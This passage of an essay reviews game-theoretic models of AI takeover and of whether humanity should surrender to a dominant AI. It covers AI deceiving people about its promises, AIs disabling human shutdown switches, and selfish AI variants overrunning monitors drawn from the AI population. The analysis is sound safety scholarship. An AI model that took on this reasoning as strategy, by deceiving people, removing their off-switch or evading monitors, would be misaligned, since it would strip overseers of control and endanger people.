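How much concern would be enough depends on what the AI has to give up. Mohseni treats an AI's payoff as a weighted average of its own goal and human welfare. The weight on human welfare must be at least

**κx / (κx + b)**

where *x* is the share of resources people need, *κ* is what the AI could produce for its own goal with all of them, and *b* is people's welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in the model's units. Suppose *κ* is 100. If people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as before, the AI must give their welfare at least 94 per cent of the weight. If they need only a billionth, the minimum is about one part in six million.

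Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the contrast holds whatever units are used. Those who think an AI could spare people at little loss to itself assume that people need a tiny share of its resources, while Mohseni is concerned with an AI whose use for resources grows faster than human needs shrink. People need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. Supporting them would therefore take a much larger share of resources for an AI confined to the Earth than it would for one that could expand into space. Keeping them alive would also take less than keeping them as prosperous as before.

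A population that capitulates and disarms is easier to destroy, but it is also less dangerous to leave alone, so an AI that cared slightly about it could more easily spare it. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with Greenblatt partly because he expects people to fight back, and so thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the main danger of resistance is that it could make sparing people risky for an AI that would otherwise have done so.

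The most promising reason to believe the AI will not punish people after they comply is that it would lose little by sparing them, which does not depend on their keeping any power. But this protects them only if the AI has some concern for them or expects something in return, and they would have to judge that without direct access to its motives.

### Records and instalments

A dominant AI would have no record of sparing a humanity that had surrendered, because humanity could surrender only once. Its earlier good conduct, like good behavior in today's tests of language models, would mostly date from a time when people could have switched it off.

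A dominant AI could build a more relevant record by making its demands of one country at a time. If the first countries to surrender remained safe and prosperous, the others would have evidence of restraint after capitulation. But the AI would have the motive of persuading other countries only until the last one surrendered. A government that had not yet surrendered could therefore conclude that the countries that had were safe for now, but not that they would stay safe.

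*Honorable AI* mentions a stranger possibility, that an AI might suspect someone outside its world was watching to see whether it kept its word before making it a larger offer. Like Greenblatt's aliens, such observers would give even an all-powerful AI a reputation to protect. Nobody can tell how much weight an AI would give this possibility, so it is a reason not to be certain of betrayal, but it doesn't help much in estimating *k*.

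Instalments help when each side can stop after the other cheats. Thompson adapts this idea to an AI that is too strong to punish and has only one chance to take what it wants. People can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants them to mine more, it must pay in advance. Suppose buying the zinc would be worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people would be worth 8. Because the AI has to wait for delivery, it will pay if it values a gain next period at 80 per cent or more of the same gain today.

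Thompson borrows the logic from a study of African traders who dealt with bandits this way. The scheme is weak protection against coercion because his AI can steal, trade or walk away, but cannot threaten to hurt people until they work, as a coercer would. It also protects only future output, so an AI that demanded warheads, data centres or off-switches, which already exist, would not need to pay for them in advance.

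People could still hand over such things in stages, but that would only postpone the concession that left them unable to resist. The AI's good behaviour before that point would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

### What people might keep

Thompson also gives the best argument that people could be safe with no weapons at all. He compares a dominant AI with a ruler who taxes his subjects instead of robbing them, because robbed subjects stop producing. Suppose the AI could either seize 100 this year and get only 10 in each later year, or take 40 in tax every year. It would choose the tax if it valued next year's income at least about 67 per cent as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can make copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might accept limits on its power, as some kings did, if people would then invest and produce more.

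The tax comes out ahead in these figures only because people are the AI's best source of income. If its machines could produce 60 a year from the same land and energy, a patient AI would have an even stronger reason to replace people. Mohseni adds that people would need to contribute more than the share of resources they consumed. Thompson thinks an AI might still let people live under such conditions if it had no use for what they owned, but it could then harm them as a side effect of its own projects.

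Dependence on human labour would also protect people unequally. According to Mohseni, if several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can play them off against each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Only a group with something the AI could not get elsewhere, or a coalition that controlled the supply, would keep its leverage. Engineers who maintained the only advanced chip factories might live well under an AI that had no reason to protect anyone else. The AI might also want their surrender most, and it could offer them better terms than everyone else.

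People might instead give up most of their weapons but keep a way to shut the AI down. They could then still punish betrayal, but the AI would have a reason to remove their ability to do so. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting down in each period, and that values reward in each period at 99 per cent of reward in the one before. The AI can expect the equivalent of about 50 periods of reward if it stays under human control, and 99, minus the cost of the takeover, if it seizes control. It therefore gains by taking over unless that would cost it more than about 49 periods of reward.

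Saklakov assumes that an attempted takeover always succeeds, which makes the attempt more attractive than it would be to a real system that might fail. He concludes that peace is stable only when the AI would be worse off if it fought. A dominant AI would meet that condition only if fighting went against its own goals, or if people kept a switch that was very hard to disable. An AI that could defeat organised resistance would be unlikely to accept such a switch.

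Goldstein discusses a related obstacle to limiting a war. Two states can each spare the other's cities because both have cities to lose, but an AI may have no civilians or territory of its own. He revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that opponents publish a list of what each would destroy in answer to a given attack. For example, a group of data centres might be matched to each human city. This could restrain an AI that had not yet won, as long as people could still attack the data centres, but after capitulating they would have nothing to put on the list.

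### Inspectors and rival AIs

If people could learn by examining an AI what it would do once it was free to do anything, they would not need to rely on its incentives. The MIRI writers agree that this would solve the problem in principle. In 2014, researchers at their institute studied programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

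The MIRI writers think that two superintelligences could make deals by similar means, but that people could not take part because they cannot read an AI's mind. They compare people to a used-car buyer who values a working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing. If the price is $8,000, he should buy only if more than 80 per cent of the cars he might be offered work. If the salesmen can see that he cannot tell the difference, they will show him the broken ones. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises to parties that could detect a lie and break them to everyone else.

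An AI could offer people tools for inspecting it, but they would need an independent way to check those tools. Saklakov also cites results showing that some general problems of finding an agent's best plan are extremely hard to compute. Those results concern the hardest cases, so they do not rule out a reliable check on a particular system. The larger difficulty is that a dominant AI could end inspections or change itself after passing one. Inspection would therefore help most before a system became dominant, when people could still refuse to let it grow.

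Competition between AIs might protect people. In Thompson's model, an AI that treats people badly loses some of them, or some of their production, to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI takes only a moderate share. This protection requires several AIs of similar strength, each able to defend its own territory, and people who can move between them. Thompson notes that it fails if the AIs collude or one becomes much stronger than the rest. Mohseni adds that competition cannot give people more than the value of what they contribute, which falls to nothing when the AIs no longer need them.

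A rival could also act as a guarantor, promising to punish the dominant AI if it broke its word, but people would have to trust the rival, as they would any outside enforcer. Mohseni makes the same objection to laws meant to outlast human leverage. After people surrendered, a rival might also want more from them than the dominant AI did, which would make it one of Pauly's spoilers.

The MIRI writers describe a more reliable arrangement between two superintelligences. The two could jointly build a third that both trusted, then transfer power to it in small amounts so that it could enforce their agreement. People could benefit only if they had a say in the third system's design and could check that it would protect them, which brings back the problem of inspection.

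Several AIs also create a danger that a single one does not. In another of Mohseni's results, an AI that leaves resources to people has less to spend on copying itself than one that keeps everything, so less generous variants will spread unless other systems detect and punish them. Suppose that aligned systems leave people a tenth of the resources, and that monitors catch a selfish variant 80 per cent of the time and take half of what it has. The average penalty of 40 per cent exceeds the tenth the variant gains, so selfish variants die out while they are rare. But if the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, they become less reliable as selfish variants multiply, and selfish variants take over once they make up more than 75 per cent of the population. If the monitors caught only 30 per cent of them at the start, the tipping point would be about 33 per cent.

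People who surrendered to a population of AIs would have to consider whether the AIs that promised not to punish them would keep that promise, and whether the systems that later replaced those AIs would keep it too. An AI that could prevent its copies from changing would avoid the second problem, but it would also have fewer rivals to hold it to its promise.

### Believing the promise and being right

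In the formula, *k* is the risk of punishment after compliance as people estimate it, and the AI's actual conduct may be quite different. Suppose again that resistance has a 10 per cent chance of success. The AI persuades people that the risk of punishment after compliance is 20 per cent, when it is actually 90. They yield because they expect to lose 60 by yielding and 90 by resisting. They lose 130 on average, because yielding has not reduced the risk of punishment. Suppose instead that the AI would certainly keep its word, but people put the risk at 80 per cent. They resist and lose 90 on average, when they would have lost only 40 by yielding.

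An AI that wanted people to yield would try to lower their estimate of *k*, whatever its true value. It could use Pauly's remedies for the assurance dilemma, such as separating its demands or publicly restraining a rival that wanted harsher terms. These are evidence of sincerity when the coercer has to sacrifice something to carry them out, but a dominant AI might sacrifice almost nothing, and it could stage the rival's threats itself.

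Fear would also help the AI, because people with no good alternative strongly want to believe that surrender will save them. MIRI writers warn that convincing yourself you have to buy a broken car doesn't make the car any better. The AI might need to convince only a few leaders. It could promise them personal safety, and they might accept a risk to everyone else that the public would have refused.

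An honest AI would also struggle to make its promise credible, because a clever enough dishonest one could offer the same statements, demonstrations and inspection tools. People might therefore reject a promise that would have saved them. To avoid that mistake, they would need evidence that a dishonest system could not produce, and nobody yet knows how to obtain it from a system more capable than its examiners.

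The theory of compellence can predict that people will yield to a dominant AI if its threat is severe and they believe its promise not to punish them afterward. Whether they would be wise to yield depends on what the AI would do once they could no longer stop it.
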